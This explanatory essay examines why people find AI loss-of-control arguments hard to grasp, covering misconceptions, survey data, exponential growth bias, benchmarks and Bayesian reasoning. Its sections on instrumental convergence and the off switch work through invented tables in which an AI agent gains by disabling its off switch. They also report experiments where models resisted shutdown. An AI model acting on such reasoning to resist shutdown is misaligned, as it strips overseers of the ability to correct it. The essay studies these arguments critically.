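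Older adults show the delay too, so it isn't just that 20-year-olds haven't had time to forget what they believed at six. In *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, Shtulman and Harrington (2016) gave the quiz to 104 younger adults, averaging about 20 years old, and 48 older adults, averaging 65. The delay was 0.36 seconds for the younger group and 0.69 seconds for the older one. This doesn't show that the conflict grows with age, because the older group answered everything more slowly and fractions accounted for a good deal of the difference. Older people took 2.1 seconds longer over the counterintuitive statements about fractions.

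The ten science professors among the older adults made fewer mistakes than the others. Their accuracy fell by only 9 percentage points on counterintuitive statements, compared with 13 for humanities professors and 20 for people outside the university. Their average delay was 0.46 seconds, compared with 0.82 for the humanities professors and 0.72 for the rest. Shtulman and Harrington treat the delays as comparable because the differences were not statistically significant. But with only ten scientists, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Few of these scientists were experts on most of the questions, either. A geologist, for example, may think about germs no more often than a historian does.

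Studies using other methods support the same conclusion. Shtulman and Young (2019), in *Why Do Logically Incompatible Beliefs Seem Psychologically Compatible?*, review studies of people with Alzheimer's disease, who often judge fire and wind to be alive and seldom mention plants when asked for examples of living things. Young children make the same mistakes, but healthy people of the patients' age generally don't. The patients had no time limit, so haste can't explain their mistakes. General damage to reasoning doesn't seem to explain them either, because the patients did as well as other people on tasks about physical objects that made similar demands.

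Brain scans are also consistent with a conflict. When physics experts correctly reject a plausible but impossible event, such as a heavy ball falling faster than a light one, they show more activity in areas that help people notice errors and hold back a response. The same areas are active in many kinds of difficult tasks, which weakens this evidence.

The review covers cultures beyond America and Europe. In South Africa, for example, people may blame AIDS on a neighbour's curse while knowing a fair amount about how the disease spreads. They can combine the two explanations by using the virus to explain how someone fell ill and the curse to explain why it was that person. Adults who hesitate over whether the sun moves round the Earth can't combine their two answers, because the answers contradict each other.

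### What slower answers can prove

A half-second delay shows that one statement was harder to judge than another, but doesn't by itself show why. Scientific American raises the possibility that people have merely learned the counterintuitive facts less well, and gives two reasons to doubt it. The students who had mastered the most science were especially slow on the counterintuitive statements, though better learning should have made them faster. And biology professors, who must know very well that plants are alive, take longer to classify plants as living than animals. The professors are the better evidence, because accurate students may just be careful people who slow down when a question looks like a trick.

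Another possibility is that word associations cause the delay. People hear "alive" more often in connection with tigers than with mushrooms, and such associations can mislead them. Most people will agree that cows drink milk, for example, although nobody has a theory that they do. Shtulman and Legare (2020), in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, compared this explanation with the one based on intuitive theories, using 134 students' responses to statements about life and matter. They measured word associations by counting how often the words in a statement appeared together in a database of millions of documents. To measure the influence of intuitive theories, they had people rate whether each thing moved by itself, had goals and sensed its surroundings, or whether one could see, feel and lift it.

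Both the ratings and the word associations helped to predict speed and accuracy, but the ratings explained three to five times as much of the variation, so word associations probably aren't the main cause. The comparison understates their effect a little, because they were measured from published documents, which only roughly match the language a student has heard since childhood.

Everyday words add another difficulty because they have more than one meaning. In a physics class, "weight" applies to anything with mass under gravity, including a cloud, but in the kitchen it means heaviness you can feel. A student who pauses over "clouds have weight" could be deciding which meaning applies, and may never have thought clouds were weightless. The timed quiz can't easily distinguish this from a conflict between two beliefs.

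In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, Shtulman and Young (2024) tested whether the right help could eliminate the delay. In their first experiment, 100 students judged statements about life and matter. Between statements, some saw scientific images, such as diagrams of forces, others saw everyday images, such as dumbbells, and the rest saw only a cross. Students who saw the scientific images gave more correct answers than either other group, but they were no faster.

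In the second experiment, 138 students judged statements about both subjects, took a seven-minute tutorial on one of them, and then judged a new set. The tutorials dealt directly with common mistakes, like a refutation text, in which the writer states a misconception, says that it is wrong and explains the correct account. The tutorial on life, for instance, explained that algae are alive though they don't seem to move, and that comets move but are not alive.

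After the tutorial, students' accuracy on counterintuitive statements about the subject it covered rose from 81% to 92%. They also answered faster, but they sped up just as much on the subject they hadn't studied, so the improvement in speed came from practice. If the tutorial had let students go straight to the scientific answer, it should have reduced the delay specifically on the subject it covered. It seems instead to have helped them choose correctly between two answers that both still came to mind. Shtulman and Young gave the second quiz straight after the lesson and didn't test students again later, so we can't tell how long the gain in accuracy would last.

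The timed studies don't settle the argument between Vosniadou and diSessa. Shtulman and Harrington think the results favour coherent theories, because the delay appeared for most concepts within each subject and because it would be odd to call scientists' beliefs fragmented. But on diSessa's account, experts keep their fragmented everyday expectations and learn when to rely on them, which would also produce a brief delay.

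The results count against a simple version of Posner's account, in which a student becomes dissatisfied with an old idea and swaps it for a better one. Most adults reject the idea that the sun goes round the Earth, but they still say "sunrise" and see the sun climb the sky. We call a coat warm because it feels warm, though it only keeps in our own heat. The old idea is often good enough for everyday decisions, such as what to wear, and everyday speech and experience keep supporting it long after a teacher has refuted it.

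Delays this short are weak evidence of how anybody would vote or answer an exam question. A physicist who hesitates for half a second over whether air has weight still believes that it does, and will get the calculation right. The old idea is more likely to matter when people answer quickly and have no reason to check. Somebody who has learned how developers train an AI might explain it well in conversation, then read a headline about a misbehaving chatbot and wonder why the company doesn't just correct the faulty line of code. The timed studies tested school science, so extending their results to AI is a guess.

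Shtulman and Young advise science teachers to warn students that the old idea will keep coming back, rather than try to eradicate the conflict. They also advise teachers to treat a student's hesitation as a sign of learning, because a student who knew only the old idea would have no reason to hesitate.

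## Why is it hard to picture an AI that is dangerous without being malicious?

Hardly anybody had used a capable chatbot before the end of 2022, so researchers have had much less time to study how people explain AI to themselves than how children think about animals or warmth. Most of what they know about how people understand AI comes from surveys.

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm, surveyed 2,301 American adults. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a separate analysis of their data, reports that 86% knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, but far fewer knew how. When asked what a chatbot does as it replies, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, and 28% said it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. A further 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses,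 and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer. Regular users did no better, as 27% of them chose word prediction and 44% chose the database.

Word prediction is the best of these answers, but the database answer is less wrong than it looks, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results, and people who encounter AI mainly this way have good reason to say that it looks things up. They would be wrong to expect an exact stored answer, though, because the model still composes its reply, which can be false. Only about half of the respondents in the 2025 survey knew that chatbots make things up.

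Gottfried and colleagues found that far more Americans associate AI first with chatbots than with robots or science fiction, so films may matter less than people assume. But someone who first thinks of a chatbot may still picture the Terminator when a pollster mentions human extinction.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists mistaken ideas about the systems behind chatbots: that they are just autocomplete, that they produce an average of the internet, that they only repeat memorised text, that they remember everything about a user (or nothing), that their safety training is a removable filter, and that they think like humans (or understand nothing). Lin finds some truth in each. For example, developers train models to predict the next word, but a model connected to other software can also run a program, read the result and try again, which nobody would expect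 of autocomplete. Half-true ideas like these are probably hard to give up because people keep seeing examples of the true half. Lin doesn't measure how many people hold them, but points out that researchers can hold them too.

Four everyday ideas seem to make the loss-of-control argument harder to understand: that people wrote the AI line by line, that a thing is either a tool or a person, that harm requires hatred or consciousness, and that we can always switch a machine off. The comparison between these ideas and the misconceptions about woodpeckers and thermostats is an inference, and each idea is correct about some AI systems.

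The evidence that people hold them is also patchy. Much of it comes from 342 people who told Rethink Priorities in 2023 why they disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. They came from an online panel, half were 30 or younger, and Rethink Priorities warns that their stated reasons may not be their real ones. A one-sentence survey answer might reflect a settled theory of AI, or the respondent might have made it up on the spot, as diSessa would expect.

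### Somebody wrote it, so somebody can fix it

Someone who thinks programmers write an AI the way they write payroll software will see a misaligned goal as a bug that nobody has fixed yet. This belief makes it hard to accept the claim that designers can't choose a trained system's goals directly.

There is reasonable evidence that many people think this way. In the Searchlight Institute's survey, 33% said chatbots learned to write because programmers wrote down rules for writing, while 39% correctly said the systems read huge amounts of text. Older people were more likely to choose the rules answer. Among people who disagreed with the statement on extinction, one wrote that AI "should be easy to program to act in responsible ways", and another that humans "will always have the ability to program AI".

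One respondent made a better argument, that companies have stopped their chatbots from producing illegal or sexual content and so "clearly can control exactly what it does". The premise is largely true, but Lin's account of safety training helps explain why the conclusion doesn't follow. Companies put filters around a model to check its inputs and outputs, and engineers can edit those filters like any other software. But much of what prevents unwanted output is further training, which alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Developers can't remove unwanted behaviour and leave everything else unchanged. They have to retrain the model, then test whether the behaviour has gone and whether anything else has changed.

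Some AI systems are written line by line, but people go wrong when they assume that every fault can be found in the code. A bank's help page that offers five buttons and a set reply to each does follow a script, and a customer who has used only that sort of chatbot is right to think somebody wrote its answers. Even a modern AI agent runs inside a lot of ordinary code, and if it deletes a folder because somebody gave it the wrong permissions, an engineer can find the setting and change it.

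### A tool or a person

Gail pictures a robot that hates us, and Dennis thinks a computer only does what somebody programmed it to do. They disagree about the danger, but they may both assume that an AI must be either a tool or a person. On this view, a tool has no aims of its own, so any danger comes from whoever uses it, while a person has aims along with feelings and a sense of self. Dennis classes AI as a tool and Gail classes it as a person, much as Chi's learners classed heat as a substance.

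The loss-of-control argument is about AI agents, which don't fit well into the category of either tool or person. An agent can work towards an outcome for hours and change its plan when a step fails, and the argument doesn't depend on whether it feels anything. Somebody who has only these two categories will find it hard to take in the claim that developers are building systems that pursue goals. They will either think of the system as a tool and take the claim as a figure of speech, or think of it as a person and ask why it would want to harm us.

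Some answers to Rethink Priorities fit this pattern. One respondent called AI "a tool that can be used for harm", which allows for misuse but not loss of control. Another thought it wasn't "free-thinking enough to be dangerous". Lin describes a similar split in public debate between people who dismiss language models as parrots and people who treat them as budding minds. He recommends asking separately what tasks a system can do and what kind of agency it has.

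*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short message could move people between these views. The study randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they produce text, another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. All participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired.

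People who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, and it appeared again nine months later in a second experiment with 604 people. The machine and tool videos didn't change the ratings, perhaps because most people already thought of language models in those ways.

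The ratings also show that people don't have to see an AI as either a tool or a person. On average, participants gave language models 4.6 out of 7 for cognitive capacities such as doing computations, but only 1.8 for emotional capacities and 1.1 for bodily ones. So people can imagine something that reasons but has no bodily needs such as hunger. But when Chen and colleagues statistically grouped capacities whose ratings rose and fell together, "having intentions" ended up in the emotional group, with free will and self-awareness. This may be why it is hard to picture an AI that is dangerous without being malicious. The argument for AI risk needs a system with something like intentions, in the thin sense that it steers towards an outcome, and many people seem to think of intentions as part of an inner life.

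If so, telling people that an AI "wants" something could mislead them. The companion video raised the average emotional rating from 1.6 to 2.2, which is still low. But the video combined intentions with companionship, so we can't tell what effect talk of goals would have alone. The researchers also measured only the immediate effect of a single message, whereas most people hear many conflicting ones.

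Thinking of AI as a tool is often sensible, since a system that translates a menu and then stops is a tool for most practical purposes. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow thinks it is fair to ask why even a very intelligent system would need desires, when it might play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without any. Gallow sets this doubt aside to examine the rest of the argument, but readers don't have to set it aside.

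### Harm without hatred

We usually judge whether a stranger is dangerous by looking for anger or ill will. This works fairly well with people, and it can lead us to think that a machine with no feelings has no reason to hurt anybody. One respondent who disagreed with the statement on extinction thought AI had no reason to take over because such systems "don't experience actual emotion". Another couldn't see "why AI would want us to be extinct". This is a sensible question if AI could cause extinction only by trying to.

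Few respondents gave this kind of answer. Rethink Priorities classified 5% of the comments, from about 17 people, as saying that AI isn't capable of harm, and some of those people meant that it wasn't intelligent enough. More people might have agreed with the idea if the researchers had asked about it directly. It may also be common among people who are worried about AI, like Gail.

People often cause harm without hatred. A town that drains a marsh to build houses destroys the frogs' habitat, though it has nothing against frogs. Instrumental convergence is meant to explain why an AI with a harmless goal might similarly treat an off switch, or the people in charge of it, as obstacles, without malice.

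Suppose a company gives an AI agent one job for the day. There is a 20% chance that somebody will switch the agent off at noon, and if that happens, any unfinished job fails. The agent could disable its off switch first thing in the morning, but the time this takes would cut its chance of success by a twentieth. The table shows the agent's chance of success for five jobs, using invented numbers.

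| Job | No risk of shutdown | 20% risk of shutdown at noon | Agent disables the switch first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a novel | 80% | 64% | 76% |
| Find a hospital a cheaper supplier | 90% | 72% | 85.5% |
| Win an online chess tournament | 60% | 48% | 57% |
| Prove a theorem | 30% | 24% | 28.5% |
| Send one email at nine o'clock | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Disabling the switch improves the agent's chances at the novel, the supplier, the chess and the theorem, although these jobs have almost nothing in common. Let *p* be the chance of success without interruptions, *s* the chance of shutdown, and *c* the share of its chances that the agent gives up by disabling the switch. The agent succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *s*) if it leaves the switch alone and *p*(1 − *c*) if it disables it. The second is larger whenever *c* is smaller than *s*, whatever the value of *p*, so the result does not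 depend on the details of the job or require the agent to fear death or dislike people.

The email is an exception because the agent sends it before anyone could interrupt. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo and colleagues (2022) make the same point about computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A coffee-fetching robot needs to survive only until it has fetched the coffee. They worry more about systems with broad goals that would take years to achieve.

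### What the table leaves out

Each agent in the table cares about only one thing, unlike most people and perhaps most AI systems. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

The table changes if the agent has a second goal. Suppose the translating agent gains 100 points for finishing the novel and loses 20 for defying the staff. It can then expect 64 points if it leaves the switch alone and 56 if it disables it, so it leaves the switch alone. Any penalty above 12 points would be enough. But if the chance of shutdown rises to 90%, leaving the switch alone is worth only 8 points, and the penalty has to exceed 68. A mild concern for what people want can stop an agent from disabling the switch when little is at stake but fail when shutdown is almost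 certain. The argument therefore depends heavily on how strongly training instils that concern, which can't be worked out from a table.

Even an agent that disables its off switch to finish a translation is a long way from one that takes over the world. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together: that power would help agents with many different goals, that such agents would probably pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The table supports only the first of these, and he thinks the danger depends on the last. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, and nobody would need to worry about it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state may seek power without trying to obliterate every rival, because it may care at least a little about the people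 who live elsewhere. (Some states have cared very little, so this comparison is only partly reassuring.)

Gallow objects to inferring what an agent will do from what would be useful to it. Being a billionaire would help most of us get what we want, but few of us try to become one, because trying takes years and usually fails. To avoid assuming any motives, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two actions, Sia's desires are equally likely to favour either one, so she is no more likely to protect herself than not.

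Gallow does find that, in other decisions, Sia would lean towards options that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, and give her more choices later. The last of these tendencies can work against her survival. Suppose that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Each further round adds another plan that starts with pulling the trigger, while only one plan starts with the safe option. If every plan is equally likely, she will probably pull the trigger. Gallow concludes that the thesis of instrumental convergence contains "grains of truth" but is "mostly false".

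Gallow's result differs from the table's because the two are based on different goals. If Sia's desires are random, Sia is as likely to prefer being off as being on. Companies build agents to finish jobs, not to pursue random goals, and agents can't finish most long jobs after someone switches them off. But companies also train agents to follow instructions, so they are unlikely to end up with either Sia or the single-minded translator.

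Sia's tendency to keep her desires matters more for AI risk than it may seem, because people would often switch off a faulty system to retrain it. Gallow accepts that she might resist being switched off for this reason. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that an agent can be perfectly rational about means and still let its goals change. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. The table is based on the definition that an action promotes a goal if it raises the chance of achieving it. Sharadin doubts that this definition, or the other leading one, can support the alarming conclusion.

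Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is less sceptical, and concludes that the idea that power is a convergent goal has "a non-trivial grain of truth". Tarsney adds that the exact probability hardly matters, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. It would be more useful to know how likely such an agent is to try when it will probably fail and failure would leave it much worse off. Although their conclusions differ, Gallow and Tarsney both find some truth in the thesis and say that the agent's chances of success and what it stands to lose need much closer attention.

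Language models have also made some older stories less convincing. Russell imagined telling a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and the system giving every living person tumours so that it could run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best even then, and it refused, saying that the aim was to save lives. This is good evidence that a modern system wouldn't misunderstand the request, but weaker evidence about what it would do, because an AI could describe our wishes perfectly and its training could still lead it to act on something else.

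### The off switch

People can turn off any machine in an ordinary house by unplugging it or removing its battery, and the machine never resists. So they naturally expect a misbehaving AI to be a nuisance only until somebody unplugs it. This makes it hard for them to believe that a capable system could escape correction. One respondent wrote to Rethink Priorities that AI "will always rely on humans", and another wrote that it could take over only if somebody gave it a physical presence.

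In a 1951 radio talk, the computing pioneer Alan Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments". This still works for most systems. A company can shut down the servers that run its chatbot, and the chatbot can't stop it. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and the people in charge have to be willing to do without the system. If a hospital has handed its rotas and drug orders to an AI, switching it off would also do some harm.

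Whether an AI would ever resist a shutdown is a separate question, and depends on what it takes the shutdown to mean. In the table of jobs, a shutdown is like a power cut, which ends the work but gives no information about whether the work was a good idea. But a person who switches an AI off usually has a reason. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses what happens when a robot takes that reason into account.

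A robot aims to do whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. For example, the plan might be to throw out a box of her old letters. Doing so gains 10 points if she wants them gone and loses 10 if she wants to keep them. The robot thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants them gone.

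If the robot acts at once, its expected score is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it switches itself off, it scores 0. If it waits, the owner will let it go ahead when she wants the letters gone and switch it off when she doesn't, so its expected score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points. The robot does best by leaving the decision to her, although nobody gave it a rule about off switches. Waiting scores 4 points more than acting at once because it avoids the expected harm in the cases where she wants to keep the letters.

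This depends on the robot being unsure and the owner choosing well. The next table shows the robot's expected points at three levels of confidence, both with an owner who never makes a mistake and with one who chooses wrongly one time in ten.

| Robot's confidence that she wants the letters gone | Act at once | Wait, perfect owner | Wait, owner wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
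| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

At 60% confidence, the robot should wait for either owner. At 95%, it should still wait for the perfect owner but ignore the fallible one. In this simplified version, waiting is better than acting at once only if the owner is wrong less often than the robot would be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off using a more realistic model of human error, in which people mostly make mistakes about unimportant things. They also describe a case in which the robot would be right not to defer. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

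Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, applies this reasoning to catastrophes. An urgent request to stop is strong evidence that continuing would end badly, so an agent that cares about people's wishes should become more willing to stop when asked. Thorstad's dog drops the disgusting things it finds on walks when he tells it to, even though it would rather eat them. He accepts that AI agents won't always do what we want, and says the dog doesn't either, "but he will not eat me". Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments to finish a task, but Thorstad argues that this is weak evidence about how they would respond to a clear warning of catastrophe.

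The robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game is unsure what its owner wants, but it is trying to give her that, so the game leaves out the possibility that the robot has the wrong aim. If training had instead produced an agent that valued finished translations for their own sake, it would learn from a request to stop only that somebody was about to interrupt it. Thorstad replies that people who expect such an agent have to justify the assumption that it would care so little about human wishes, and he doesn't think they have done so. The game also makes the human the robot's only source of information about her wishes. A robot that could learn about them in some other way might disable its off switch, find out what she wants and then decide for itself.

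Making an agent defer to people can also make it less useful. Designers can't make it as unsure as possible, because an agent with no idea what its owner wants can't pick a sensible plan to propose. In the game, the loss grows with the number of possible plans. Thorstad finds a similar problem with a different approach, in which researchers trained simple agents to collect coins without favoring longer or shorter runs. Such an agent has no reason to resist a shutdown, but it will often choose a short run even when a long one would earn far more coins. A company that sells AI agents would lose customers if its product kept stopping to ask, so it has a reason to make the agent more confident than it should be.

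## Why are fast growth and events without precedent hard to reason about?

How soon people need to worry about an AI that resists being switched off depends partly on how fast AI is improving. People tend to misjudge rapid growth, and they also struggle to judge the chance of something that has never happened. Either difficulty could make a sound warning seem far-fetched. But both also make it easy for people who believe a weak warning to dismiss their critics by saying they don't understand exponentials.

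### Guessing where doubling leads

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in each period, as money does at a fixed rate of compound interest. People tend to underestimate how large such a quantity will become, an error called exponential growth bias. William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated it in 1975 by asking people to estimate, without calculating, how a rapidly growing series would continue. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants gave answers below half the correct value, and two-thirds gave answers below a tenth of it.

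In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five steps later the series reaches about 22,000. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* summarises the 1975 results in a simple model. If the true series multiplies by *e*^*b* at each step, people continue it as though the factor were about *e*^(*βb*), with *β* typically below 0.2. Someone with a *β* of 0.2 would multiply by only about 1.2 each time and end up at about 400. Seeing more of the series didn't help. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found much smaller errors when people saw the growth expressed as a decreasing series, such as the land available per person in a growing population.

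*Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) reports an experiment from March 2020, when the news was full of warnings about how fast Covid-19 could spread. The 227 participants were nearly all students at Swiss universities, and the experiment excluded students of subjects such as mathematics and physics. Participants read that 974 people in a country had caught a disease, and estimated the number after 30 days. One group read that cases grew by 26% a day, and the other that cases doubled every three days, which is practically the same rate. The table compares the doubling with a straight-line guess that adds 974 cases every three days.

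| Day | Straight line | Doubling every three days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 974 | 974 |
| 3 | 1,948 | 1,948 |
| 9 | 3,896 | 7,792 |
| 15 | 5,844 | 31,168 |
| 21 | 7,792 | 124,672 |
| 30 | 10,714 | 997,376 |

Exponential growth and straight-line growth look the same for the first three days, but by day 30 the exponential figure is 93 times the straight-line one. Among people who guessed the day 30 figure after seeing the daily percentage growth, the median guess was 15,000, not far above the straight line, and 90% guessed too low. The group that saw the doubling time did much better, with a median of 256,000, but 67% of them still guessed too low.

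These students already knew about the bias. At the end, 83% of the first group and 91% of the second said that most other participants had probably guessed too low. So warning people that they underestimate exponential growth may not help much by itself. Describing the growth differently in the question seems to help more. When cases doubled every eight days, the median guess in the doubling group was 15,000, slightly above the true figure of about 13,000.

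In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, Kucharski suggests two rules of thumb for estimating exponential growth. Dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time, and ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand. At 26% growth a day, cases double in just under three days, and a thousand cases become about a million in a month.

Education helps less reliably. Cordes, Foltice and Langer, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, separate errors of arithmetic, which a pocket calculator can fix, from errors in understanding the problem, which it can't. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, gave a short lesson on graphs of exponential growth to people with a background in the humanities and people with one in the formal sciences. The two groups performed about equally beforehand, but the second learned more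 from the lesson. Years of mathematics hadn't removed the bias, though they seem to have made it easier to correct. (The bathtub error is a separate problem, since people make it even when nothing grows exponentially.)

### Test scores that shoot up

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that exponential growth bias makes forecasts of self-improving AI feel unrealistic, so people dismiss them. This is plausible, but the experiments the paper cites for the bias were about pollution and disease. The loss-of-control argument also depends on AI eventually surpassing people, not on exponential growth. The speed affects how long people have to prepare.

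AI has improved quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement, and measures how often human judges rate the result at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, and that a later model scored 15.8%. The figure had risen to 41.3% by November 2026, when Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

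That is about four doublings in a little over a year. Anyone who assumed in October 2025 that scores would rise by a point or two a year was badly wrong. But if the score kept doubling at this rate, it would pass 100% by about March 2027, which is impossible. A percentage can grow exponentially only for a while, and even then the growth may come from how the test is built.

A hypothetical exam has 100 questions at nine levels of difficulty, with most questions at the middle levels. A student moves up exactly one level every three months and can then answer every question at that level or below.

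| Quarter | Questions at the new level | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2% |
| 2 | 5 | 7% |
| 3 | 12 | 19% |
| 4 | 19 | 38% |
| 5 | 24 | 62% |
| 6 | 19 | 81% |
| 7 | 12 | 93% |
| 8 | 5 | 98% |
| 9 | 2 | 100% |

The score more than triples in the second quarter and hardly moves in the ninth, although the student improves at the same pace throughout. Someone might conclude that progress was exponential if they saw only the first four scores, or that it had stalled if they saw only the last three. The student can keep improving for years after the ninth quarter without the score reflecting it.

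Something like this may have happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that the research group Epoch AI had declared the top tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished between the best models. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* puts the new score at 98%. These scores don't show whether mathematical ability grew exponentially, steadily or in one jump, and the next model can gain at most two points however much better it is.

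The exam also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a revision in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In the top tier, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. A model could lose marks for a right answer on the old version, so scores from 2025 and 2026 aren't strictly comparable. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety gave models tested after the launch better software, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI to criticise their work, so part of the rise to 15.8% may come from those changes.

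The gains are still real, since an acceptable animation is useful to a client whatever the shape of the curve. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give two reasons in *We tried to automate Epoch* to expect scores to overstate usefulness. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. When they tried leading models on Epoch AI's own office work, GPT-6 Astra averaged 65%, well below its score on the mathematics.

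A measure without a ceiling would be better evidence of exponential growth. One candidate is the length of the tasks an agent can reliably finish, measured in human working time, because that length can double indefinitely. This measure works fairly well for programming. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so a project's length is a poor predictor of how hard it is for an AI.

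### Trends that bend

A healthy baby roughly doubles its birth weight in five months. If it kept growing at that rate, a 3.5-kilogram newborn would weigh about 14 tonnes on its fifth birthday. Parents don't expect this, because they have seen other children grow up. People who underestimate an epidemic may be relying on the same sensible expectation that fast growth usually slows down, but the epidemic doesn't slow down soon enough for their guess to be right.

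AI experts can understand extrapolation and still reject it because they expect current methods to stop improving. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Only 27% agreed that existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and 42% agreed that it is too far away to be worth worrying about. A researcher who expects current methods to stall has no reason to extrapolate from current scores, and explaining exponential growth with the story about grains of rice on a chessboard wouldn't address that doubt. The survey is small, about 90% of the people invited didn't reply, and it predates the models of 2026, so the proportions may have changed a good deal.

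Still, people who object that trends bend need to say at what point this one will. An epidemic slows when it runs short of people to infect, but by then a large part of the population may have been ill. AI progress could slow because of the cost of chips and electricity, or because researchers run out of ideas. The first claim in the loss-of-control argument fails if progress slows before AI can do most of what people can, but a later slowdown would not be reassuring. People who extend the trend also need to explain why they expect whatever drove the past gains to continue.

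### Nothing has happened yet

Hundreds of millions of people have used capable chatbots since the end of 2022, and no AI has taken over anything. This feels reassuring, partly because people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. The examples of an AI takeover that come to mind are from films, which people know are fiction.

Experience can be a poor guide to rare events. Suppose a family has lived for 20 years on a floodplain where the chance of a serious flood is 1% a year. The chance that they have never seen one is 0.99^20, or about 82%. They would probably have seen no flood whether or not the house was at risk, so they have learned very little from those 20 years.

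Under Bayes' rule, evidence counts against an idea to the extent that it would be less likely if the idea were true than if it were false. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is dangerous and a 50% chance that it is safe, and then no catastrophe happens for four years. If AI is safe, four years without a catastrophe were certain. The table uses invented numbers to show what she should believe afterwards for three versions of the dangerous view.

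| If AI is dangerous, the yearly chance of catastrophe so far was | Chance of four quiet years | Dana's belief that AI is dangerous falls from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 40% |
| Zero, because no system was yet capable enough | 100% | 50% (no change) |

For the middle row, her new belief is (0.5 × 0.66) ÷ (0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 1), or about 40%. The quiet years nearly refute the claim that chatbots like those of 2023 would probably destroy us within a year or two. They are mild evidence against a moderate danger that has been present all along, and no evidence against a danger that begins only when a system can escape correction. The loss-of-control argument is mostly about this last kind of danger.

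Supporters of a theory that predicts calm right up to the disaster should be slightly uncomfortable, because such a theory is hard to test and people have used the same reasoning to defend many false prophecies. They can make it easier to test by saying what we should see before the disaster. Suppose Dana thinks there is an 80% chance that researchers would find AI agents resisting shutdown in experiments if AI is dangerous, and a 40% chance if it is safe. If she starts out 50% confident that AI is dangerous, her confidence should rise to 67% if researchers find resistance and fall to 25% if they look properly and don't find it. Researchers have found some resistance, but critics such as Thorstad would dispute the 80% and 40% figures, since a safe system might also resist in an experiment.

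People can never look back on their own extinction, so the historical record would contain no case of human extinction however high the risk had been. Philosophers disagree about how far survivors should correct for this. The problem matters much less for smaller disasters, which leave plenty of witnesses.

### Do people shut out messages about death?

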